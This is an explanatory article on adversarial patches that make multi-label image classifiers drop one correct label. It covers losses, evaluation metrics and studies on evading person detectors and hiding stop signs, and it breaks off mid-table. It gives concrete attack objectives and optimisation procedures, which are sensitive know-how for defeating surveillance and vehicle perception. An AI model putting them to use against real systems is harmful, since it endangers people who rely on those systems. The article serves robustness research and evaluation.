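# Adversarial patches that suppress a target class in multi-label image classifiers

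## What does it mean for a patch to suppress one label?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that names what a picture shows. Many classifiers return exactly one name, but a multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class on a fixed list, so it can label a single street photograph "person", "car" and "dog". *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) lists traffic recognition in autonomous vehicles, video surveillance and product identification at shop checkouts among the uses of multi-label classifiers.

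An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change a classifier's output. It can be printed and placed in the scene or pasted in by software. The best-known patches make a classifier report something that is absent from the scene. A suppression patch instead makes the classifier omit a correct label (the suppressed label), even though a person could still easily recognise the object in the image. How hard this is depends on how the classifier computes its output from the pixels.

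### How a multi-label classifier decides

The network first condenses the image x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), which all classes share. In the simplest design a last layer then weighs those features separately for each class c and produces a raw score, the logit:

z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

Here w_c holds the weights of class c and b_c is a constant. Newer designs have more elaborate last layers but still produce one logit per class. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) describes the usual rule for turning logits into labels. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts each logit into a probability, and the label counts as present if that probability reaches the decision threshold of 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, this happens when the logit is at least zero. A stricter threshold of 0.8 would require a logit of about 1.39.

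The output is therefore a string of ones and zeros, one digit per class. The 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of test photographs, allow just over a million possible outputs, and the 80 classes of the larger MS-COCO collection allow about 10^24.

A single-label classifier usually ends in a softmax layer instead, which computes the probability of class c as

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

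with the sum running over all classes. These probabilities add up to one, so any share that one class gains comes from the others. The rest of the network can be much the same in both cases. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, built their multi-label classifier from Inception v3, a network designed for single-label classification, by replacing its softmax layer with sigmoids and retraining it.

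### The patch of 2017

The adversarial patch in its present form dates from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image too slightly to notice, and the attacker had to compute a new change for each image. Brown and colleagues instead replaced part of the image with a clearly visible patch, and they looked for a single patch that would work in new scenes.

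Their formulation rests on a patch operator, A(d, x, e, t), which applies a transformation t (a rotation, say, or a change of size) to the patch d and then pastes the result into the image x at location e. Everything outside the pasted region stays as it was. Jacob and colleagues write the same constraint with a mask r that is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it:

r ∘ x + (1 − r) ∘ x′

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ supplies the content of the patch. The attacker has complete freedom inside the mask and none outside it.

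To find the patch, Brown and colleagues maximised an average:

d̂ = arg max over d of E[ log P(ŷ | A(d, x, e, t)) ]

The class ŷ is the destination class, the one the patch should make the classifier report, and E is the average over randomly drawn images, locations and transformations. The computer draws one of each, pastes in the current patch, runs the network, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the log-probability of ŷ, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it. It repeats this many times without changing the network's weights. The procedure is a variant of Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and co-workers had developed to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Drawing many images makes the patch universal, meant for pictures outside the set on which the attacker optimised it. Drawing many positions and rotations gives it some tolerance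 to being moved.

Brown and colleagues tried this on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large single-label photograph collection, with "toaster" as the destination class. In one arm they optimised a patch on all five networks and tested it on the same five. In another they optimised on four and tested on the fifth. The source model is the network on which an attacker optimises a patch, and the victim model is the network on which the patch is tested. A test is white-box if the attacker has the victim's parameters and gradients and black-box otherwise, so the arm with the held-out fifth network was black-box. For each patch size they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test images. The control, a photograph of a real toaster, did far worse than the optimised patches.

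The paper became famous for a physical demonstration. VGG16, one of the five networks, classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence. After a printed sticker was added to the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result because VGG16 was one of the source models.

Black-box attack settings differ a good deal in difficulty. An attacker may be able to query the victim and read its scores, or may get back only the final labels. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted three score-based attacks and five label-only attacks to multi-label classifiers in *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*. Kong, Luo and colleagues focus on the label-only case in *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels*. An attacker can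 also make no queries and hope that a patch made on a source model will also work on the victim, as in the test on the fifth network.

### Why adding a class need not remove one

A patch can lower a label's softmax probability without reducing the classifier's evidence for that label, so the numbers for the 2017 sticker do not establish that it made the banana disappear. Suppose a softmax classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a banana the logits 4 for "banana", 3 for "toaster" and 0 for "other". The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, so the banana's probability is 54.6 / 75.7, or 0.72. Now add a patch that raises the toaster's logit to 7 and leaves the other two unchanged. The toaster's exponential rises to 1,097, and the banana's probability falls to 54.6 / 1,152, or 0.05. The classifier's answer is now "toaster", although its evidence for a banana is as strong as before.

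When the same logits for banana and toaster go through sigmoids, the banana's probability is σ(4) = 0.98 with or without the patch, and the toaster's rises from 0.95 to 0.999. (The class "other" isn't needed here, since a multi-label classifier can assign no labels.) Both labels are above the threshold before and after, so a user would notice no change.

In a softmax classifier, the banana's probability changes with the toaster's logit at the rate −p_banana × p_toaster, which is about −0.19 at the start of the example, but with sigmoids the rate is zero. To suppress "banana" at a threshold of 0.5, a patch has to lower the banana's own logit from 4 to below 0, taking the odds of a banana from about 55 to 1 to worse than even. An objective that rewards only a higher toaster score does not reward this change, so suppression needs an objective that refers to the suppressed label.

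Mahmood and Elhamifar draw the same contrast for perturbations spread over the whole image, noting that turning off a label in a single-label model always produces another label, whereas labels in a multi-label model can coexist and an attacker may turn any subset of them on or off. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran nine attack algorithms against two multi-label classifiers to make them report as many labels as possible. On some combinations of model and dataset, a few of the algorithms made the classifier report every label in the dataset at once. Softmax probabilities could never all pass a threshold of 0.5, because they sum to one. These perturbations also covered the whole image, and a patch has far fewer pixels, but the result concerns the output rule, which is the same for both kinds of attack.

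Brown and colleagues thought the patch exploits the way single-label tasks are set up. In their account, a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as true, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected an object detector to classify a toaster patch as a toaster without changing how it classified the rest of the image. They did not test this, but a multi-label classifier would probably behave similarly, because its sigmoid outputs score each label separately.

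The example is simplified in that it changes the toaster's logit while holding the banana's fixed. A real patch acts on the features, which both classes share. If the patch changes the features by Δf, every logit shifts by its own w_c · Δf, so a patch made to add "toaster" may well lower "banana" by accident. Some classifiers also link their labels by design. ML-GCN, one of the two that Liu and colleagues attacked, uses a graph of which labels tend to occur together. Jacob and colleagues treat a multi-label classifier as a row of separate yes-or-no classifiers and call the predictions for each class independent. This correctly describes the decision rule, since each digit of the output can be read without the others, but an attacker who changes one logit may still change the rest.

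Some multi-label systems have no threshold. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that return the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their scores. Under that rule, the labels compete again. If k is 3, a patch that lifts three absent classes above "banana" removes it from the output without changing its logit. A result from a top-k system is therefore weak evidence about a classifier with thresholds, and from here on "multi-label classifier" means one with thresholds.

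### Suppression among the multi-label attacks

Song and colleagues gave an early formal definition of a targeted multi-label attack. The attacker chooses two non-overlapping sets of labels, A to change and B to keep. The attack succeeds if the classifier's decision on every label in A flips and its decision on every label in B stays correct. Decisions on labels in neither set don't affect success. Each label has only two possible values, so the attacker doesn't need to specify a destination class.

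In these terms, suppression means that A contains a single label that is truly present. The choice of labels for B also matters. If B is empty, a patch that removes every label from the output counts as a success, but if B contains every other label, the patch must remove "person" and keep "dog" and "car". Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) note in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* that a loss computed only on the chosen labels often alters the predictions for others as well. A claim of suppression means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenters checked for these side effects, called collateral changes.

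Several choices of A have names in the literature. Liu and colleagues collect six from earlier work and add a seventh, "showing many labels". They credit "hiding all" to *Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2021) and the other five to Song and colleagues. However, the experimental set-up in Song's paper lists only four of those five, omitting "hiding single". The table shows what each one means for a photograph of a person and a dog, with a classifier whose classes are person, dog, sheep and car.

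| Attack | What the attacker wants | Output if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding single | Remove one present label, picked at random for each image | person |
| Reduction | Remove one fixed label (here "person") from images that contain it | dog |
| Hiding all | Remove every label | nothing |
| Augmentation | Add one fixed label (here "sheep") | person, dog, sheep |
| Showing many | Add as many labels as possible | person, dog, sheep, car |
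| Random | Remove one present label and add one absent label | person, sheep |
| Extreme | Reverse every label | sheep, car |

Suppression by a universal patch is a case of reduction. Hiding single looks almost identical for any one image, but the label to be hidden varies from image to image. A patch with fixed pixels cannot change to match, so hiding single suits attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. In their reduction experiment, Song and colleagues picked "person", the most frequent label in their data, and drew 100 images that each contained a person and at least one other labelled object. They put the remaining 19 labels in B. The second object matters because an image of a person alone has no other correct label for the attack to preserve.

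Success at hiding all labels is a poor guide to whether an attack can remove one label selectively, because the other labels disappear too. Chen and colleagues report that most of their adapted black-box attacks hid all labels in more than 60% of cases on ML-GCN and more than 30% on ML-LIW, the other classifier they tried. Those figures don't show how often the same methods could remove "person" and keep "dog". They also come from faint noise spread over the whole image, as do the results of Song, of Liu, and of Mahmood and Elhamifar, so the names in the table apply to patches but the success rates do not.

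Song's definition requires the altered image to be close enough to the original that a person would barely notice the change. This requirement also has to be dropped, because a patch is plainly visible. A limit on the patch's area replaces the limit on how much each pixel may change.

### Covering the object, and hiding it from a detector

The definition must also require that the altered image have the same true labels as the original. A sheet of cardboard that hides a dog will stop a classifier from reporting "dog", but it isn't adversarial, because the dog is no longer in the picture. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a patch placed at random will sometimes land on the object. The usual control is a patch of random noise with the same size and position. Any suppression by the optimised patch beyond that of the control comes from its pattern. Measurements of the suppression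 rate, the share of correctly labelled images in which the classifier stops reporting the label once the patch is added, should include this comparison.

An early study of hiding people from cameras shows how much the control can matter. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised patches against YOLOv2, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector locates each object as well as labelling it. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and makes five predictions in every cell, each consisting of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class. Thys and colleagues pasted their patches onto the people in a set of pedestrian photographs and measured the percentage of the original detections that remained. A control patch of random noise reduced this to 87.14%, a patch optimised to lower the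 "person" score reduced it to 77.58%, and one optimised to lower objectness reduced it to 26.46%.

The most effective of these attacks targeted the objectness score, which a multi-label classifier does not have. The attack on the class score is the closest to suppression, but it beat plain noise by less than ten percentage points. It also tended to make the detector label a person as some other class. One patch, made by attacking the class score and objectness together, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. This is much like the toaster displacing the banana, and an attacker could not count on such displacement with sigmoids. So neither the 26% nor the 78% can be used to predict how well a patch would work on a multi-label classifier.

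The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. If a patch hides one of three people from a detector, the attack on that person has worked. A multi-label classifier has a single "person" logit for the whole image, and the two people still visible will often be enough to keep it above the threshold. The patch must overcome the evidence from everyone in the image, including people it does not touch. But it need not lie on any of them. The classifier uses features from the whole image, so a patch in one corner might suppress the label of an object in another.

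## How should the suppression of a label be measured?

A suppression rate means little on its own. The same patch can suppress the label at one decision threshold and fail at another, and a blank piece of card might have caused some of the same suppression.

### Which images to count

Suppose 1,000 photographs contain a dog and the classifier reports "dog" in 900 of them. With the patch added, it still reports "dog" in 540 of the 900. The patch has suppressed the label in 360 images, so the raw suppression rate is 360 / 900, or 40%. The other 100 photographs should be excluded because the classifier missed those dogs without the patch. If it still misses them with the patch, dividing all the misses by all the photographs gives 460 / 1,000, or 46%, which counts some of the classifier's own errors as suppression by the patch.

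In symbols, let p(x) be the label's probability for the clean image, p(x′) its probability once the patch is in place, and τ the decision threshold. Among the test images that truly contain the object,

suppression rate = N[p(x) ≥ τ and p(x′) < τ] / N[p(x) ≥ τ]

where N counts the images that meet the condition in brackets. Work on other attacks uses the same kind of fraction. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks against models that combine sound, images and text, leaves out inputs that the model got wrong beforehand, so that its ordinary errors don't inflate the success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025) does likewise for classifiers of radar images but then averages the result over all classes. A suppression test should skip that last step, since it concerns one class.

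Song and colleagues were stricter and attacked only images for which the classifier got every label right. This makes side effects easy to see, but it favours images that are easy to classify and may be impractical on large datasets. *JMA* (2024), which presents a general method for targeted attacks, used correctly classified test images where possible. For MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with 81 classes, it used random images because the classifier got at least one label wrong in every image. A suppression test can avoid this problem by requiring only that the label under attack be right. A universal patch must also be tested on images that were not used to optimise it.

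### Controls, position and size

Some of the 360 losses may have nothing to do with the patch's pattern, because any patch covers part of the background and puts a foreign shape into the picture. To measure this effect, the experimenter repeats the test with a plain grey patch of the same size in the same places. If 860 of the 900 images keep the label under the grey patch, 40 images, or 4.4%, lose it. That leaves 40 − 4.4 = 35.6 percentage points for the optimised pattern. The 95% margin of error on that difference is between 3 and 4 points either way, depending on how many images lose the label under both patches.

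Grey is a mild control because it has no texture. Random noise, which Thys and colleagues used, is harsher. If noise suppressed the label in 90 of the 900 images here, the share attributable to the pattern would fall to 30 points. A real object of the same size, such as the toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used, tests whether any eye-catching addition would have had the same effect. Such an object may lower the other logits through the shared features. The fairest figure is obtained by subtracting the effect of the most damaging control.

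None of these patches may overlap the object. MS-COCO includes the locations of its objects, so an experimenter can place the patches to avoid them. Photographs in which the object fills the frame have to be excluded. This probably makes suppression look easier than it is, because the smaller objects that remain tend to give the classifier less evidence for the patch to overcome. A report should therefore state how many images were excluded.

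Patch size is best given as a share of the image's area, because networks take inputs of different sizes. The three classifiers that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked in *When Measures are Unreliable* take square inputs 224, 300 and 448 pixels wide. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels would cover 5.0% of the smallest input and 1.2% of the largest. Patch size also matters for defences, because certified recall, a proven lower bound on the share of true labels still reported, holds only for patches of a stated size.

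### The decision threshold

Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "dog" from 2.5 to 0.5, so that the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.62. The classifier no longer predicts "dog" at a threshold of 0.8, but still does at 0.5. Two experimenters using these thresholds would disagree about whether the patch succeeded, even though it had the same effect on the network.

Raising the threshold doesn't always raise the suppression rate, because it also changes which images are included in the test. A dog image with a clean probability of 0.7 is included at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The images that remain at 0.8 start with higher logits, but each needs a smaller drop to lose the label than it would at 0.5.

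Song and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues set it at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent if their scores are probabilities rescaled to that range. The owner of a real system may choose a different threshold, and Sun and colleagues say the best one is generally hard to determine. It is therefore safer to report the suppression rate at several thresholds, all fixed in advance on clean images, along with the change in the logit.

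A result measured at a single threshold can be fragile. Song and colleagues used whole-image attacks to try to remove "person" from 100 photographs. One attack, ML-CW, succeeded in 93 images but left the average probability of "person" close to the threshold of 0.5, because its loss does not favor lowering the probability any further once it passes the threshold. A somewhat lower threshold would have restored the label in many of the images. Another attack, Rank II, succeeded in all 100 and pushed the probability far below 0.5, but it changed the pixels about three times as much.

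### Changes in the other labels

Mahmood and Elhamifar measure collateral change with a non-target flip rate, the percentage of the other labels whose yes-or-no decision differs from the one on the clean image. In their 2025 work on universal perturbations, the rate was 6.5% on MS-COCO when they attacked one label at a time, optimising a separate perturbation for each. The classifier was trained with Asymmetric Loss (ASL).

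A 6.5% flip rate is larger than it sounds because most of the labels in the calculation are absent from any given picture. The experiments used 40 of the MS-COCO classes. If the rate covers the 39 classes not under attack, 6.5% means about 2.5 changed labels per image, and a typical MS-COCO training image has only 2.9 labels. If a patch meant to remove "person" from a photograph of a person, a dog and a car wipes out all three labels, only two of the 39 other decisions change. The flip rate is then 5.1%, so this patch would look more selective than the measured attack even though it blanked the entire output.

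A study can avoid this by reporting two separate numbers: the share of the other correct labels that disappear and the average number of false labels that appear. Both need the same grey and noise controls as the suppression rate, and both should cover every patched image. Mahmood and Elhamifar average only over images in which the attack succeeded, which leaves out any damage done by failed attacks.

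What counts as damage depends on how the labels relate to one another. Suppose a patch removes "boat" from a picture with no other vehicle in it. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) argue that "vehicle" should go too, because an output with "vehicle" but not "boat" looks inconsistent. They therefore report a naive fooling rate, which counts an attack as successful if the chosen labels change, and a semantic one, which also requires the output to be consistent. For one attack on a single label in PASCAL VOC, against a classifier trained with ASL, the naive rate was 100% and the semantic rate 52.8%. An experimenter who wanted every other label to stay would instead count the loss of "vehicle" as collateral change.

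### Average precision

Many papers on multi-label classification summarise accuracy as mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precision for each class. To compute the average precision for "dog", one sorts the test images from highest to lowest "dog" probability and works down the list. At each image that contains a dog, one notes the share of images so far that contain dogs. The average of those shares is the average precision for "dog".

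Average precision depends only on the order of the images, not on a threshold. If a patch lowers the "dog" logit by 3 in every test image, the order and the average precision stay the same. But at a probability threshold of 0.5, every dog image whose logit was between 0 and 3 loses its label.

Averaging over classes makes the loss look even smaller. With 80 classes, a fall in the average precision for "dog" from 0.9 to zero lowers the mean by only about 1.1 percentage points. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a similar effect for overall accuracy, in an attack on the training of a sound classifier. Trained with 48 truck examples labelled "car", the classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so even a complete failure on trucks could have lowered overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

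Average precision can also exaggerate an attack's success. Song and colleagues rated their attacks by scoring the classifier's output against the labels the attacker wanted, so a high average precision meant a successful attack. In their experiment on removing "person", the three best attacks had nearly the same mean average precision but very different effects on the label.

| Attack | Mean average precision for the attacker's labels | Images still labelled "person" |
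|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 0.995 | 7% |
| Rank I | 0.980 | 98% |
| Rank II | 1.000 | 0% |

Rank I only requires "person" to rank below the other true labels. If "dog" has a probability of 0.99 and "person" 0.98, this requirement is already met, but a classifier that uses a threshold still reports both labels.

### Top-k measures

Precision at k is the share of true labels among the k highest-scoring ones. Suppression can leave it unchanged. For example, an image might show a person, a dog, a chair and a table. With k = 3, if the top three labels change from person, dog and chair to dog, chair and table, precision stays at 100% although "person" has dropped out of the top three.

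Sun and colleagues built an attack around this weakness. For a single label s to be removed, the quantity they minimise is, in essence,

(α/2)‖ε‖² + [f_s − f_(k+1)]₊ + [f_(k) − min f_y]₊

Here ε is the change to the image, f_(k) is the k-th highest score, the minimum is over the other true labels y, and [a]₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The first term keeps the change small, and α sets its weight. The second term is zero once s is outside the top k, and the third raises the other true labels to take its place.

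They tested it on MS-COCO with perturbations spread over the whole image, choosing images with more than k true labels so that another true label could always replace the one removed. With k = 3, the attack removed "person" from the top three in every image, while mean average precision at k, a version of the measure restricted to the top k labels, fell by only 0.13. An older type of attack, adapted to remove the same label, succeeded in 99.6% of images but lowered the measure by 0.61, because it let absent classes into the top three. A fall in the measure therefore reveals the cruder attack but largely fails to reveal the one designed to avoid detection. The newer attack was less well hidden on NUS-WIDE, where they targeted a group of building labels. With k = 2, the measure fell by 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the older attack.

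These results do not show whether "person" would have disappeared from the output of a classifier with a fixed threshold, because the top-k rule, as Hu and colleagues describe it, amounts to a threshold that varies from image to image.

### Why published success rates don't match

The targeted success rate from single-label studies measures how often the classifier's answer is the destination class. If a toaster patch changes the answer from "banana" to "slug", the attack has failed by this measure even though "banana" is gone. An answer of "toaster" counts as a success whether or not the banana's logit has fallen. The targeted success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the suppression rate, and no formula converts one into the other.

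Multi-label studies also differ in how they measure suppression. Suppose a classifier reports person, dog, car and chair for a clean image, and these are also its four highest-scoring labels. The attacker wants to remove only "person". After the attack, the classifier reports dog, car, chair and sheep. The table applies several published definitions to this result, including one for text classifiers from *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025).

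| Source | What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The chosen label flips and all protected labels stay correct | Failure, if "sheep" is protected |
| Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) | The chosen label flips; other changes go into a separate rate | Success |
| *JMA* | The whole output matches the attacker's target | Failure |
| Hu and colleagues, untargeted attack | Every true label leaves the top k | Failure |
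| *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* | The share of original labels removed, averaged over inputs | 25% |

An attack that removed the dog, the car and the chair but left the person would score 75% on the last measure. The requirement in *JMA* becomes harder to meet as the number of classes grows. If an attack gets each of 20 labels right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole output is right only 54% of the time.

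Some studies don't concern a named label. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (2020) estimates the worst loss an attacker could cause across the labels, a measure of the classifier's general weakness. In *GSBA^K* (2025), the attacker tries to fill the top K places with chosen labels that are absent from the image, and the difficulty depends on how high those labels already score.

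The same definition can give different figures on different sets of images. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) measured transfer between classifiers using only images on which the attack had already fooled the source model. If an attack fools the source model on 60% of images, and half of those also fool the victim model, this method gives a transfer rate of 50%, but the attack fooled both models on only 30% of all images.

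## How does an objective aimed at the decision boundary work?

To suppress a label, a patch has to lower the label's logit z below the decision threshold, which is z = 0 for a probability threshold of 0.5. A decision-boundary objective expresses this aim as a loss, a number calculated from the classifier's output and reduced by adjusting the patch's pixels. Several losses would work, and all of them push the logit down, but they differ greatly in how strongly they do so.

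### Four losses for one logit

Cross-entropy is the obvious choice, because engineers train most classifiers with it. Training a classifier to report that no dog is present means minimising −log(1 − σ(z)), the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to "absent". Since 1 − σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^z), the loss is

L(z) = log(1 + e^z)

To make a suppression patch, an attacker minimises the same expression on images that do contain a dog, changing the patch instead of the network's weights. The derivative of L with respect to z is σ(z), the label's current probability, so the gradient shrinks as the logit falls. It drops from 0.98 at z = 4 to 0.018 at z = −4, which is well past the point where the label disappears.

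Minimising the probability σ(z) itself hardly lowers the logit z of a label the classifier is confident about, even though the threshold applies to the probability, because the sigmoid is nearly flat when z is large. Its derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is only 0.018 at z = 4. The cross-entropy gradient is 1 + e^z times as large, which is 56 times at z = 4 and almost 3,000 times at z = 8.

A third option is to minimise the logit. The loss's gradient with respect to the logit is then 1 everywhere, so it is as strong for a confident label as for a doubtful one. The drawback is that the gradient stays at 1 even after the label has been removed. Lowering a logit from −4 to −10 reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 4 to −2, although only the second change removes a label.

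A hinge loss, max(0, z + m), pushes the logit z down with a gradient of 1 until z is a margin m below zero, then stops. For a threshold τ other than 0.5, the logit has to fall below t = log(τ / (1 − τ)), and the hinge becomes max(0, z − t + m). This correction matters when the classifier uses a low threshold. At τ = 0.1, t is about −2.2, so a hinge that stops at z = −1 would leave the label in the output with a probability of 0.27. The other three losses do not include the threshold.

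| Loss | Formula | Push at z = 4 | Push at z = 1 | Push at z = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards "absent" | log(1 + e^z) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.018 |
| Probability | σ(z) | 0.018 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Logit | z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | max(0, z + 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge, margin 1 | max(0, z + 1)² | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The squared hinge in the last row comes from Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), who used it in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* to hide people from object detectors that count a positive score as a detection. They stopped at −1 so that the patch would suppress scores just below zero as well as positive ones, without using its limited capacity on scores already far below. Against the detector YOLOv2, the average precision for "person" was 63.6% on clean images, 48.0% with a grey patch over each person and 10.7% with a patch optimised on that detector. They describe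 the YOLOv2 score they attacked as measuring the strength of the "person" class. The gap between the optimised patch and its control is much wider than the one Thys and colleagues found when they attacked YOLOv2's class score, though the two groups used different training images and measures. In both cases the patch lay on the person, so neither result shows what a patch elsewhere in the scene can do to a classifier.

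### One step over a batch

The computer needs to know how each pixel of the patch affects the loss. By the chain rule, that is the push from the table multiplied by the effect of the pixel on the logit:

∂L/∂d = L′(z) · ∂z/∂d

The second factor depends on the network and the image and is the same for every loss. For a single image, all losses with a nonzero gradient therefore change the pixels in the same direction, and a larger step can make up for a small gradient. But many images share a universal patch, and the loss determines how much each image influences it.

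Suppose a batch contains three dog photographs whose logits with the current patch are 4, 1 and −4, and that the pixels affect all three logits equally strongly. Under cross-entropy, the confident image contributes 57% of the total gradient magnitude, the borderline one 42% and the one that has already lost its label 1%. Under the probability loss, the shares are 8%, 85% and 8%, so the confident image counts no more than the one already suppressed. The raw logit gives each image a third. The hinge splits the total equally between the two images that still have the label, and the squared hinge gives 71% to the confident one. Raising the step size changes none of these shares. A patch optimised on the probability would therefore tend to suppress the label in borderline images but not in confident ones, while the squared hinge risks putting most of the weight on a few images that no patch of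 that size can change.

The full objective usually has a second part, the total variation of the patch:

TV(d) = Σ √[(d_(i+1,j) − d_(i,j))² + (d_(i,j+1) − d_(i,j))²]

The sum measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right. A plain grey patch scores zero, while a black-and-white checkerboard of 50 by 50 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, scores roughly 3,500. The term favours smooth patches. Wu and colleagues wanted a smooth patch because their software shrank a high-resolution patch to fit each person, so some of its pixels almost never reached the detector and received no useful adjustment. The smoothness term pushes the values of those pixels towards those of their neighbours.

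Each optimisation step follows the loop that Brown and colleagues used, except that every image in the batch contains the target class and the optimiser averages the suppression loss over the batch. It adds the gradient of the total variation, multiplied by a weight γ, to the gradient of that average. It then moves the patch's pixels a small distance against the combined gradient and clips any values outside the valid image range.

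The weight γ is hard to set because the two terms have very different scales. The cross-entropy for a logit of 4 is about 4, while the smoothness term for the checkerboard is 3,500. Their balance also shifts during the run. As labels disappear, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks but the smoothness gradient does not, and smoothing can erase part of the pattern until some of the labels return. *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024) handles this in its comparison of patch methods by rescaling each gradient to a standard length before adding them in fixed proportions. Rescaling removes differences in a gradient's overall size but preserves each image's share of it, so the choice of loss still matters.

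They trained each patch for 100,000 steps with 50 images per step, drawn from a set of 40,000, for a total of 5 million patched images. They repeated this at three step sizes and kept the patch with the lowest loss. These patches had a destination class and were made for single-label classifiers, but a suppression patch would be trained in the same way with a different loss.

### From adding a class to removing one

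The objective of Brown and colleagues, the log-probability of a destination class, puts some downward pressure on the true class's logit in a softmax classifier. The derivative of log p_toaster with respect to the banana's logit is −p_banana. In the earlier example, its magnitude starts at 0.72 and falls to 0.05 by the time toaster is the top class. With sigmoid outputs, this derivative is always zero.

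Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, added the missing pressure. They maximised

z_destination − z_source

where the source class is the one the classifier reported for the clean image. They worked with logits because these, unlike softmax probabilities, do not depend directly on one another, and they found that this sped up the optimisation. The second half of the expression is the logit loss from the table, and it pushes the true class down with a constant strength of 1 however far ahead the destination class is. Used alone on a multi-label classifier, it would be a suppression objective.

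They tested it on Inception v3, a single-label network, with square patches that covered about 2% of the image and avoided the main object. When they optimised a patch for one image and one position, the classifier stopped giving the original answer in 98% of cases, but moving the patch by a single pixel brought the answer back. They then drew a random image and position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and made universal patches for 14 destination classes. On 100 unseen images, with the patch in the bottom right corner, 78.9% of attempts removed the original class from first place and 74.1% put the destination class there. (A version whose pixel values could exceed the normal range reached 100% and 89%, but no printer or image file could reproduce it.)

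The two percentages are close, so the destination class took first place in nearly all the cases where the original class lost it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the original logit fell. A patch that succeeded mostly by raising the destination logit would have little effect on a classifier with thresholds.

Karmon and colleagues also investigated how such a small patch could fool the classifier. They adjusted the pixels of patched images, both inside and outside the patch, until the classifier returned to the original class. Much of the required change fell outside the patch, on features of the original object, and in some images the patch itself barely changed. They took this as evidence against Brown and colleagues' suggestion that a patch works by being the most salient thing in the picture. The result is also encouraging for suppression, because a patch that was only more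 salient than the other objects would have no obvious way to lower their logits.

The first losses written for thresholds came from Song and colleagues, who worked with faint changes to the whole image. In their ML-CW attack, the part of the loss that concerns the label to be removed is

λ · max(0, p − 0.5)

where p is the label's probability and λ sets the weight of this part against the size of the change. (Similar terms protect the other labels.) This is a hinge on the probability, with no margin, and it has the weakness of the probability loss: for a label with a logit of 4, the push is 0.018λ. Song and colleagues started with λ at 100,000 and tried ten values for each image, multiplying λ by ten or halving it depending on the result. A large λ can rescue a weak push when there is only one image to alter. In a batch that shares one patch, it would multiply every image's push equally and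 leave the confident images as neglected as before.

The Rank II attack pushed "person" much further below 0.5 than ML-CW did because it stops only when the removed label scores lower than every label that was absent to begin with, and most of those have probabilities near zero. Distance from the threshold should give some protection against small disturbances, but it did not guarantee it here. When Song and colleagues saved the altered images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, the probabilities moved back towards their original values for both attacks. A patch has much stronger contrasts and may survive compression better.

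Their comparison also shows why the optimisation needs many steps. In one test, the attacker had to remove one label and add another in each of 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. A single-step attack failed to change 90% of the chosen labels. ML-CW, which took up to 1,000 steps for each value of λ, failed on 5%.

### Hiding a stop sign from a multi-label classifier

Direct evidence on patches and multi-label classifiers is scarce. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tests patches meant to make such classifiers miss a stop sign. The paper mainly studies patches whose effect switches on or off when a second object, the trigger, enters the scene, so every test was run both with and without the trigger.

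Both classifiers extracted features with ResNet-50, a widely used image network. One passed them to ML-GCN, the graph-based design mentioned earlier, and the other to an attention-based decoder, which weighs different parts of the image for each label. Jiang and colleagues used images from MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC 2007. For MS-COCO, they trained on the 118,000 training images and tested on 100 validation images. The results in the table are white-box.

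The table gives the percentage of tests in which the classifier missed the sign when it was supposed to. The figures in brackets count only tests in which it also reported the sign correctly in the other condition.

| Classifier and images | Patch meant to hide the sign only with the trigger | Patch meant to hide the sign only without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
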